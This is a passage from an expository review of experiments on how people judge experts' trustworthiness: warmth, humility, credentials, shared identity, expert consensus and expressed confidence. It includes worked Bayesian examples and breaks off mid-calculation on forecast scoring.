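Neither manner nor quality detectably changed the sentences. Younan and Martire suggest that jurors pay less attention to likeability when a decision is this serious. They may be right, but the sentences did not detectably differ even between 15 hours of interviews and half an hour, so this measure would probably have missed an effect of manner too. Each version had only 37 to 57 jurors, and many people have settled views on the death penalty. The ratings show that manner affects how convincing people find testimony, not just how much they like the expert, but we don't know whether it affects what they decide.

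### Humility and candor

The likeable psychologist was also humble, and the dislikeable one was arrogant and disingenuous, so jurors may have responded to signs of honesty as well as charm. Younan and Martire criticize earlier experiments for a similar overlap, because the likeable expert also admitted he might be mistaken.

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) studied intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about Dr. Susan Moore, an invented researcher working on treatments for long Covid. In the humble version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version described only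 her research.

Readers rated her trustworthiness at 6.43 out of 7 in the humble version, 6.17 in the neutral one and 5.62 in the arrogant one. Koetke and colleagues found a similar pattern with 369 people who read about a psychologist studying conversations across political divides. A third experiment, with 371 people, featured a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants. It had no neutral version, but humility again raised trust. Varying the scientist's gender in the second experiment and race in the third made no detectable difference.

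They measured trustworthiness with the Muenster inventory, so we can see which dimension changed most. The table gives partial eta squared for each.

| Topic of the research | Benevolence | Integrity | Expertise | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Covid | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Political divides | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Plant-rich diet | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

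Although humility is about knowledge, it affected ratings of benevolence most and ratings of expertise least, perhaps because someone who listens to others also seems to care about them. It affected belief in the research much less than trust in the researcher. The smaller effect could still matter in practice, since 36% of those who read about the humble climate scientist asked for information on changing their diet, against 21% of those who read about the arrogant one.

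In these three experiments, readers learned about the scientist's character from a description. In a final experiment, with 679 people, the scientist had to convey humility herself, in an interview about the benefits of taking a break from social media. She either showed personal humility (for example, by admitting that her original predictions had been wrong), explained the limits of her methods, explained the limits of her results, or did none of these.

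Trust in the researcher barely changed, from 6.05 in the neutral interview to between 6.15 and 6.28 in the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, though scores this high left little room for improvement. Belief in her research fell from 5.39 in the neutral interview to 5.02 when she explained the limits of her methods and 4.89 when she explained the limits of her results. It was almost unchanged, at 5.32, when she showed personal humility.

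The readers may have been responding sensibly when these two approaches "backfired", as Koetke and colleagues put it. Someone who hears that a finding might not hold for other people should be less sure of it, however honest the scientist seems. But readers of the neutral interview had no way of knowing what it left out. Readers will believe a scientist who keeps quiet about her study's weaknesses more than one who explains them, and they won't trust her less unless they find out what she omitted.

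Fiske and Dupree suggested that scientists could seem warmer by sharing information openly instead of trying to persuade, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The review calls it an open question whether more openness about uncertainty increases trust. In the social media experiment, such openness did little to increase trust and reduced persuasion. Admitting a past mistake may work better than listing limitations. Koetke and colleagues cite earlier work in which scientists who admitted mistakes seemed more trustworthy, and in their own final experiment, admitting a wrong prediction barely reduced how much people believed the scientist.

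The experiments on manner and on humility also agree that people usually rate a neutrally described expert closer to the warm or humble version than to the cold or arrogant one. Dr. Moore lost 0.55 points of trust by seeming arrogant and gained only 0.26 by seeming humble, and the gain was not statistically significant. People seem to assume that an expert is decent until he gives them a reason to think otherwise, which fits badly with the stereotype of the cold scientist. If they expected experts to be cold and arrogant, a neutral description should have done about as badly as a cold one.

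### Whether warmth is relevant evidence

Younan and Martire see the penalty for dislikeable experts as a problem because they take likeability to be unrelated to the quality of an expert's evidence. They argue that no evidence shows likeable experts give sounder opinions. This is weaker than showing that they don't, so it doesn't establish that warmth is only a distraction.

It also suits a courtroom better than a clinic. A juror needs to know whether the psychologist is impartial, not whether he cares about the juror. But the knee patient has to worry about what her surgeon wants, so his benevolence and integrity are as relevant to her as his skill. If an operation is right for half of all patients like her, an honest surgeon whose judgment is right 80% of the time will advise her correctly 80% of the time. An equally skilled surgeon who recommends an operation to everyone, because operations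 pay, will be right only 50% of the time. She would be better off with an honest surgeon whose judgment was right 65% of the time.

A patient can observe a surgeon's manner, but its value as a cue to honesty depends on which surgeons are warm. Suppose that of 100 surgeons, 70 are honest and 30 recommend an operation to everyone out of self-interest. If 56 of the honest surgeons and 15 of the self-interested ones are warm, then 56 of the 71 warm surgeons are honest (79%), compared with 14 of the 29 cold ones (48%), so warmth is a useful cue. But surgeons can easily learn to act warm. If 24 of the 30 self-interested surgeons are warm, 70% of both warm and cold surgeons are honest, and the cue is worthless. If 29 of them are warm, 14 of the 15 remaining cold surgeons are honest, and the patient should prefer a cold one.

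Even real kindness doesn't guarantee candor, as when a doctor who hates to upset people makes a prognosis sound better than it is.

None of these experiments measured how often warm or humble experts are right, so we can't tell from them which of these cases is most realistic. Some indirect evidence links humility to accuracy. Koetke and colleagues cite research in which people low in intellectual humility were more overconfident and worse at noticing gaps in their knowledge. But that research concerns actual humility, while laypeople can judge only how humble an expert seems. A colleague's report, like the one about Dr. Moore, is presumably harder to arrange than a modest remark in an interview. The reports had larger effects on trust than the interviews, but the interviews also differed in topic and subtlety, so we can't conclude that readers discounted humility because the scientist displayed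 it herself.

The choice experiment by Seyd and colleagues comes closest to separating good intentions from honesty, because it assigned the two traits to imaginary scientists independently. Scientists described as concerned for ordinary people gained 13 percentage points, averaged over honest and less honest scientists. Politicians gained 16 points from the same description, only slightly more, although Seyd and colleagues had expected benevolence to matter more for politicians. But participants were told of the scientists' concern as a fact, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a display of it.

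Hendriks and colleagues, whose descriptions of integrity and benevolence overlapped, suggest a case that would separate the two: a scientist who follows every rule of honest research but works only for the recognition of other experts. A similar test is needed to separate friendliness from good intentions. A researcher could describe a charming surgeon who earns a fee for each operation and a curt one on a fixed salary, and then swap their manners. If patients still preferred the charming surgeon after learning about the fee, they would be responding to charm itself. If the preference disappeared, they had probably been using his manner to guess at his motives, and stopped once the fee gave them better evidence.

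## Experiments on credentials and shared identity

A patient can learn her surgeon's title without meeting him, but not whether he is charming. In most experiments on titles and reputations, researchers give two groups the same message and change only the name attached to it.

### The same article from Oppenheimer and from Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current disputes. An article on whether an atomic submarine was feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. An article on selling antihistamines without a prescription was attributed to either a medical journal or a mass-circulation picture magazine. In an earlier survey, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

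Five days before reading the articles, the students gave their opinions on the four topics in what looked like an unrelated poll. They gave them again right after reading and once more four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the main results are based on 244 article readings, four per student.

Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved toward an article's conclusion and subtracted the cases in which they moved away. The net figure was 23.0% when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 6.6% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Students learned about the same amount from both, answering an average of 3.36 of four factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 3.26 after a distrusted one.

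The gap varied a lot by topic. For submarines, the figures were 36% and zero. For the future of cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%). That reversal may be due to chance, since there were only about 30 students on each side, or the students may have thought a gossip columnist would know something about movies.

The experiment is a rather blunt test of credentials, because American students in 1951 presumably doubted Pravda's honesty more than its knowledge of engineering. It also lacked a neutral source, so the gap might come from trust in Oppenheimer or distrust of Pravda. Hovland and Weiss attributed it mainly to distrust and called for a neutral baseline. Younan and Martire later included one when they tested likeable and dislikeable witnesses.

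After four weeks the gap had gone, as the net change from the students' original opinions had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the argument for submarines but no longer thought of Pravda when the subject came up. Psychologists call this delayed gain for a distrusted source the sleeper effect.

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, looked for that gain in seven replications with 656 people and did not find it. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a 2004 synthesis that did find it under certain conditions, such as when people had thought hard about the message. Gillig and Greenwald did replicate the other half of the result, the fading of a trusted source's advantage, among people who were not prepared to argue against the message. A famous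 name may therefore help a surgeon whose patient decides this week more than a scientist hoping to change opinion over a year.

### Credentials and personal stakes

Petty and Cacioppo's account holds that people use credentials to save effort. If so, people should rely on credentials less when the outcome affects them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this with 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording which argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some were told that the change might come the following year, and others that it would come in ten years, after they had left.

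The researchers attributed the report either to a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. They also varied the strength of its arguments. The strong version cited statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had adopted the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

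The table shows how much each difference changed the students' support for the exam, in standard deviations, calculated from the average attitudes of the eight groups.

| When the exam would start | Effect of the expert source | Effect of strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| In ten years | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Students who might have to sit the exam relied on the arguments and almost ignored the source, while students who would never sit it did roughly the reverse. However, there were only about 18 students in each group, and the difference in the source's effect between those who might sit the exam and those who wouldn't only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.92, against a threshold of about 3.91).

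The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Princeton commission scored 6.8 and the high school class 5.7. Strong arguments made a much bigger difference, raising the rating from 4.9 to 7.6. Goldman and Grundmann disagree about whether arguing well is good evidence of expertise, but these students treated it as good evidence.

The students could judge the arguments because they concerned tests and jobs, which students know something about. The knee patient has as much at stake as any of them but can't tell a strong argument about cartilage from a weak one. Petty and colleagues varied the students' motivation but not their ability to judge the arguments, so their result doesn't imply that she will disregard the surgeon's title.

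### Replications of the involvement result

Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern for likeability. People with little at stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one, while people with more at stake were persuaded slightly more by the five. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can count arguments without thinking about them, so the number of arguments may be a cue too. They therefore varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number at eight.

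Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel pooled earlier experiments and found a narrower effect than the theory predicts. Low motivation or ability increased the influence of a credible source only when people had no prior attitude on the issue and couldn't form one from the message. This describes the knee patient fairly well if she has never thought about cartilage before, but not someone who already has firm views on vaccines.

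Direct attempts to repeat the original experiments have gone less well. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, repeated a 1983 companion experiment, which used advertisements for disposable razors, with 673 students in the United States, Britain and Australia. They reproduced three of its 27 findings. But the endorsers were celebrities, not experts, and only 36% of the American and Australian participants recognized them, compared with 94% in 1983. The results from those two countries can therefore hardly show when people use an endorser as a cue. Participants there also found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones.

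Kerr and colleagues also cite a 1989 meta-analysis by the psychologists Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly, who raised the more serious worry that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo obtained the predicted results. Petty, Cacioppo and two co-authors had already argued in 1987 that replications most likely failed because other researchers had changed or left out essential features of the theory.

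Two larger projects tested the other half of the theory, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to good arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, records that 2,365 participants preferred strong arguments, but that enjoyment of thinking made no reliable difference to this preference. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that a later attempt, with 1,219 people at nine sites and a revised procedure, found the predicted difference, though it was much smaller than before. Neither project varied the source's expertise, so they give only indirect reason to think the 0.7 in the table is too high.

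There is also some doubt about how much effort a credential saves. Meinert and Krämer (2022), in *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, timed 185 people as they chose between sources. A sign of expertise made them faster, as expected if they used it as a shortcut. But their choices still depended on the other information they had, which someone using a strict shortcut would ignore.

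### Nonsense from a scientist and a guru

People may believe scientists partly because what scientists say tends to make sense. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) removed this possibility by having 10,195 participants in 24 countries each rate two passages of impressive-sounding gibberish, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. The researchers randomly varied which passage was credited to whom. The scientist appeared in front of a chalkboard and the guru in front of stars.

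Participants rated the scientist's gibberish 0.70 points more credible on a scale from 1 to 7. The scientist was rated more credible in every country, and the gap varied only modestly between countries. The gap was 0.83 when Hoogeveen and colleagues used only the first passage that each person read, so it was not just the result of comparing the two men.

The researchers had predicted no overall difference, because they thought that less religious people would favor the scientist and very religious people the guru. Instead, people of average religiosity favored the scientist by 0.70 points. Each standard deviation of religiosity reduced that gap by 0.21 points, so someone one standard deviation above the average would still favor the scientist by about half a point (0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49). The gap narrowed mostly because religious participants rated the guru higher. They also rated the scientist's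 passage slightly higher.

About 76% of participants rated the nonsense attributed to the scientist at or above the middle of the scale, and 55% did so for the guru's. These figures don't necessarily show widespread gullibility, because the most common answer was the midpoint itself, which may just mean "I can't tell". Participants also earned nothing for being right. People who can't make sense of a passage have only the speaker to go on, and scientists have a good record of saying things that sound absurd and turn out to be true. The speaker's identity is usually a useful cue, but the researchers made it uninformative here by attributing nonsense to both speakers.

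Participants spent slightly longer on the scientist's passage, with a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0. The difference is tiny, but it does not support the idea that they saw a scientist and stopped thinking, a shortcut that should have reduced reading time. They may have tried harder to find a meaning because they assumed there was one.

As in the comparison of Oppenheimer and Pravda, the experiment had no neutral source, so the 0.70-point difference may reflect respect for scientists, suspicion of gurus or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another study in which readers found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no author, so a respected name can apparently raise ratings. The two men in their own experiment differed in looks and setting as well as profession.

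The word "scientist" also leaves out the field, and a real credential in the wrong field can mislead. Hoogeveen and colleagues open with the example of Scott Atlas, a White House adviser on Covid-19 who told the public he was giving them "the science". Atlas is a radiologist, and infectious disease specialists publicly disputed what he said. Johnson's survey respondents said they valued a degree in a closely related field. Hovland and Weiss couldn't test whether a matching field affects whom people believe, because they gave each trusted source a suitable topic and never, for example, attributed an article on antihistamines to Oppenheimer.

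### Experts from one's own group

Shared identity, like a title, can be a cue to whom to believe. A listener who can't judge a claim may ask whether the speaker belongs to her own group and, if so, take that as a sign that he means well. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people use similarity in worldview as a stand-in for benevolence and reliability. A believer who asks whether a treatment is compatible with her faith, for example, has good reason to prefer a doctor who shares it, but their shared faith gives her much less reason to trust him on whether the treatment works.

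Johnson's respondents considered demographic resemblance a weak cue, but experiments on religion suggest that other kinds of similarity matter more. In one experiment described by Hoogeveen and colleagues, evangelical Christians were more likely to accept a statement that contradicted their own views when it came from a religious leader of their own group than when it came from an outsider. The effect depended on how much contact they had had with the leader's group. In another experiment, Christians were more affected by a prayer said for them when they believed the person praying was Christian.

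The leaders contradicted their listeners, so the evangelicals can't simply have liked hearing their own opinions. This helps separate shared identity from agreement, which usually go together. For example, a conservative who trusts a conservative economist may be responding to the economist's politics or to his conclusions.

Agreement has a considerable effect of its own. Hovland and Weiss gave the students identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources, and asked whether each author's facts justified his conclusion. The table shows how many said yes.

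| Student's opinion beforehand | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the article | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| Disagreed or didn't know | 50.0% | 36.7% |

Agreeing beforehand was associated with an increase of 22 points for trusted sources and 15 for distrusted ones. Changing the source made a difference of about 21 points among students who already agreed and 13 among the others. Prior opinion therefore mattered about as much as whether the source was trusted, like Oppenheimer, or distrusted, like Pravda. The researchers could assign sources but not prior opinions, so students who agreed may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

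### Motive or prior belief

Kahan argues that people show this sort of favoritism to protect their standing in their group. The main objection is that a person with no such motive could favor the same experts. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe recent Bayesian accounts, in which people combine new information with what they already believe about the claim and its source. Under these accounts, two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

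Suppose that half of all vaccine researchers are good judges, right 90% of the time about whether a vaccine is safe, and that the other half do no better than a coin. Anna is 80% sure that a certain vaccine is safe. A researcher she knows nothing about says that it is. By her lights, a good judge would say this with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a poor judge with probability 0.5. The chance that he is a good judge is therefore 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If he had called the vaccine unsafe, the corresponding figure would be 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. Ben is only 20% sure that the vaccine is safe, so for him the two figures change places. Anna and Ben will disagree about whether the same man is an expert, and neither cares what their friends think.

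Both accounts predict that people will favor the scientist who agrees with them. An experiment that attributes two opposite conclusions to the same scientist and asks people whether he is an expert therefore can't show which account is right.

The calculation also implies that Anna should become less sure that the vaccine is safe when a researcher calls it unsafe. Because researchers are right 70% of the time on average, her confidence should fall from 80% to about 63%. She can reasonably think less of the researcher, but if she also stays 80% sure, something other than this calculation is influencing her.

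Even a shift away from the expert's view does not prove a motive. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention that strong conservatives who distrust science may become less convinced that people cause global warming after they hear that scientists agree on it. If Anna was 80% confident in the vaccine and thought the researcher worked for a rival company and was right only 30% of the time, his warning should raise her confidence to about 90%. This Bayesian calculation does not show whether her distrust is justified. It also takes her starting confidence as given, even though she may have reached it by listening only to her own side.

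Better designs separate the effect of group membership from the effect of prior belief. One way is to measure people's beliefs about the claim beforehand, then compare members of different groups who were equally sure. If they still rate the scientist differently, prior belief doesn't fully explain the difference. But a crude measure will treat some people as equally sure when they are not, and part of that difference in belief will then look like an effect of the group.

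Another way to rule out the influence of prior beliefs about a claim is to choose one on which nobody has a view. Hoogeveen and colleagues did this by using gibberish, which had no connection to vaccines, climate or any other political dispute. Participants couldn't already have had beliefs about the gibberish, so such beliefs can't explain the effect of religiosity. Their beliefs about gurus could still explain it, without any desire to protect a religious identity.

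Prior beliefs about the source are harder to exclude, but a track record can outweigh them. Suppose two advisers, one from Anna's party and one from the other, say which of two jars holds more beans. Anna knows that one of them is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, and she gives odds of 4 to 1 that the better one is from her party. She then sees her party's adviser get five answers out of ten right, and the other adviser eight. These results are 64 times as likely if the other adviser is the better one, so her odds should now be 16 to 1 that he is. If she still asks her party's adviser, her prior of 4 to 1 can't explain it. She may prefer dealing with someone from her own party, and a researcher would have to pay her for correct answers to find out whether that is the reason.

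Researchers can also change the motive directly by letting some participants answer in private and telling others that members of their group will see their answers. On Kahan's account, people should favor their own experts more when the group is watching. On the Bayesian account, the answers should be the same in both conditions because prior beliefs are the same. But someone who privately trusts the other side's expert may hide it in public, so researchers also need to measure what people do with the advice, not just what they say about the adviser.

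## Experiments on agreement among experts

The knee patient need not stop at two surgeons. If she asks five and all of them recommend the operation, she will probably feel much surer than she did after the first. Goldman counted the agreement of other experts among a novice's five kinds of evidence, but its value depends on how those experts reached their opinions. (An adviser's agreement with the patient's own first guess is a different cue, which belongs with the experiments on repeated advice.)

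### Why agreement needs independence

Suppose the patient starts with even odds that the operation would help, and each surgeon is right 60% of the time. A surgeon then recommends it with probability 0.6 if it would help and 0.4 if it would not, so one recommendation multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the five surgeons are independent, meaning that one surgeon's mistake does not make another's more likely, her odds become

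1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

which is a probability of 88%. If four of them merely repeated the first surgeon's report, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and she should be 60% sure, exactly as if she had asked only him. Surgeons can also be dependent without copying. Five who rely on the same flawed trial may all make the same mistake without ever having met.

*Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews mathematical models in which a majority can be much more accurate than its individual members. If independent surgeons are each right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

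A slight suspicion of copying removes much of this benefit. Say the patient thinks there is a 10% chance that the other four repeated the first surgeon's opinion. Five recommendations out of five then have a probability of

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.130

if the operation would help, and

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.049

if it would not. Her odds are about 2.6 to 1, so she should be 73% sure instead of 88%. Copiers always agree, while five independent surgeons this fallible rarely do, so the agreement itself makes copying more likely.

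People treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when they know nothing about the topic. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 British participants, who judged informants to be more accurate and more competent when the informants agreed with each other. Participants drew this conclusion less strongly when the informants were systematically biased, which is sensible because a shared bias can produce agreement on a wrong answer. Pfänder and colleagues speculate that people who understand little science may think scientists are competent partly because scientists agree.

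### The illusion of consensus

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when several reports rest on one source. They ran five experiments, each with 240 Americans. In the first, two groups read five invented news articles about Japan's economy, four optimistic and one pessimistic. The optimistic articles each cited a different expert for one group (a true consensus) and all cited the same expert for the other (a false consensus). A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

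If each expert is right 60% of the time, four independent experts against one justify odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance that the four are right. One expert against one leaves the odds even, however many journalists quote the optimist. The false consensus had almost the same effect as the true one, though it should have had no more effect than one article on each side. The table shows how many points each consensus added compared with that baseline.

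| Claim | True consensus | False consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve (news articles) | 15 | 13 |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy (student essays) | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with participants naming the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear was on a school campus (news articles) | 23 | 4 |

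Most participants could pick out the experts they had read about from a list, and the pattern was the same among those who made no mistakes, so it did not arise simply because participants overlooked the repeated name. In the essay experiment, every favorable essay contained the same six facts, so the pattern also did not arise just because they had read more arguments than the third group.

In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants whether articles are more believable when they all cite one source or when each cites its own. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the shared source, and 33% saw no difference. Even those who chose separate sources did not respond to them significantly more strongly. But each group included only about 40 of these people, and their ratings differed by 6 points in the expected direction, so the result does not show that they ignored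 their own principle.

The differences in the first three experiments were 2, 1 and 3 points, again all in the expected direction. None was statistically significant, and each experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several points. The evidence for the illusion therefore better supports the claim that people discount a shared source far too little than the claim that they don't discount it at all.

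Yousif and colleagues cite a real-world example from a study of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on the same person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. Someone who read several of these blogs might have mistaken one person's claims for agreement among several experts.

### When people can tell that sources are independent

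Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, offered a more charitable explanation, that participants may have doubted whether the four experts in the true consensus were independent. Economists often use the same official statistics, and nothing in the articles ruled out that these four had done so. As the example of the surgeons shows, a small doubt about independence is enough to justify giving a consensus much less weight.

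In three experiments, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found the illusion of consensus when it was unclear whether the sources were independent. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes their materials, which were tweets that cited pollsters. When participants understood that the pollsters had gathered their evidence independently, the true consensus persuaded them more than the false one. People can therefore take independence into account when someone points it out. News articles and social media posts seldom point it out, so the ambiguous version of the experiment is closer to ordinary life.

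Doubt about independence explains why a true consensus was hardly more persuasive than a false one, but not why the false one was persuasive at all. If participants had treated all four articles as one expert's opinion, their ratings should have been close to those of the group that read one article on each side, but they were 13 points higher.

Participants may have thought that four journalists would not all choose the same expert unless she was good. Suppose such an expert is right 80% of the time, and the pessimist 60%. The odds in her favor are then 4 to 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives her a 73% chance of being right, not far from the 77% that four ordinary experts would justify. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report that people exposed to a false consensus often say the frequently cited source seemed especially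 credible. Inferring that a source is good because several people chose it is reasonable when they are journalists who know whom to call, but less so when they are students writing essays on Swedish taxes, although Yousif and colleagues concede that students too might have picked the most persuasive source. Repetition may also make a claim seem truer merely because it is familiar.

People notice some forms of dependence between sources without help. In the experiments in Mercier and Miton's *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency* (2019), participants gave a majority less weight when its members had all got their opinion from the same hearsay. Mercier and Miton argue that people are good at using cues that were available and reliable during human evolution, and worse at using others. For example, villagers have always had to judge whether three neighbors saw a leopard themselves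 or heard about it from the same person, but citations in economics articles are recent.

The bear experiment fits this explanation. Articles reporting a bear added only 4 points when they all relied on one student, compared with 23 when each relied on a different student. Yousif and colleagues suggest instead that people discount a shared source when the fact is easy to know, since anyone can recognize a bear. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the bear was both easy to recognize and the kind of thing people have always gossiped about.

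People also notice more easily that sources rely on the same expert as the repetition becomes more obvious. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people one post for genetically modified crops and one against, then added posts to one side, three at a time, until that side had ten. The first three added posts raised confidence about equally whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. As more were added, confidence kept rising when the experts were different but leveled off when the expert was the same. A second experiment, in which most of the posts opposed the crops, gave the same result.

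The 60% calculation implies that someone who hears only one expert on each side should stay at even odds throughout. Participants stopped adding weight to the repeated expert, but they apparently did not remove the weight they had already added. The researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. Less attentive readers, such as people scrolling on a phone, may take longer to notice that the professor is always the same.

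### Telling people how many scientists agree

Experiments with invented articles do not show how much a real consensus persuades people who have already heard about the issue. Večkalov and colleagues tested this with 10,527 participants in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and others read a control message.

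The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a random person who read the message scores higher than a random person who didn't, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
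| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message changed people's perception of the scientific consensus roughly five times as much as it changed their own beliefs. The first effect partly reflects memory, since someone who has just read "97%" can repeat it when asked. The data slightly favored the conclusion that the message had no effect on support for public action. Earlier meta-analyses, based mostly on American studies, found similar effects of 0.56 for perceived consensus and 0.09 to 0.12 for personal attitudes.

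These effects are far smaller than the one in the first experiment on Japan's economy, where a true consensus raised agreement by 0.74 standard deviations. Participants there probably had no firm opinion about Japan and had just read arguments on both sides. The climate participants had often heard the message before and on average already estimated the consensus at 85%, so learning that it is 97% gave them little new evidence. They were also recruited largely through social media, and 68% had a university degree, so many presumably accepted human-caused climate change from the start. Scientific agreement may have had much of its influence on them before the experiment, so the small effects do not show that people disregard it.

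### Who counts sources and who traces them

An average effect can be near zero because people respond in opposite ways. To check for this, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, analyzed the judgments of 75 people on 60 claims each, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged or whether a mayor had saved a child from a fire. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100, read four social media posts about it, and rated it again. The posts were evenly divided on a third of the claims and all agreed on the rest, where they cited either four different sources or the same one.

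All but three participants shifted their beliefs further when the posts agreed than when they were divided, typically by 23 points. Citing different sources added only 2 points on average, about the same as in the first experiments by Yousif and colleagues, but few participants showed an effect close to that average. Different sources were more persuasive for 22% of participants and a shared source for 8%, typically by 9 points in both groups. The other 70% showed no clear preference, though 20 claims of each kind are too few to detect a small one.

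These preferences were fairly stable. Among participants with a clear preference, the size of the difference in the first session correlated 0.57 with its size in the second, on another day. The 8% may have reasoned that a source which convinced four people must be good, but Alister and colleagues could not test this. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, their 2025 journal article, reports a similar pattern among 78 Americans and that many participants changed sides rather than only adjusting their ratings.

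The claims also varied in how knowable they were. Agreement persuaded people more about events that someone could have witnessed than about matters of taste, such as whether flying is a better superpower than invisibility. But the independence of the sources mattered no more for knowable claims than for others, which counts against Yousif and colleagues' explanation of the bear result. This test isn't quite equivalent to the bear experiment, because even a shared source in these posts was usually a news organization or university that had investigated the claim, rather than one student who said he saw a bear.

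Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, varied the number of posts on each side of an argument separately from the number of people who wrote them. Both affected belief, but the number of posts had the larger effect. Whether the posts gave different reasons made little difference.

Almost everyone responds to apparent agreement, but most people count how many sources agree more readily than they check where those sources got their views. The knee patient would often learn more from checking this than from getting another opinion. If she has a 10% suspicion that all her surgeons are repeating the first one, a sixth matching recommendation should lower her confidence from 73% to 70%, because perfect agreement makes copying more likely. If she learns instead that the original five examined her separately and without seeing each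 other's reports, and she has no other reason to think their errors are linked, her confidence should rise to 88%.

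## Advice experiments on expressed confidence

When the knee patient can't find out how her surgeons reached their opinions, she can hear how sure they claim to be. If one says "you definitely need this operation" and another says "I think it might help," she will probably give more weight to the one who sounds certain.

Researchers have often tested the effect of expressed confidence with the judge–adviser system, in which a participant revises her own estimate after receiving an adviser's. They vary the adviser's confidence by attaching a statement such as "95% confident" to the advice. Written advice excludes voice and posture, which a later section covers. This omission may not matter much, because Sah and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants met their advisers face to face and written statements of confidence still affected them most.

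### Two forecasters who were right equally often

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*) had college students evaluate two invented financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The advisers always leaned the same way on each stock, but one gave more extreme estimates. If the moderate adviser said 65%, the extreme one said 80%. They were therefore right about the same stocks, 18 out of 24 according to Sah and colleagues. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident, yet the students tended to prefer the extreme one in all three. His confidence also affected how many correct forecasts they thought he had made.

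There is a more charitable reading of this preference. Suppose that the moderate adviser gives every stock a 75% chance of rising, the extreme one gives every stock 90%, and 18 of the 24 rise. On those 18 stocks the extreme adviser's number was closer to what happened. A common way to score forecasts is the squared distance from the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so that lower is better. The moderate adviser's average is

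(18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 ≈ 0.19

and the extreme adviser's is

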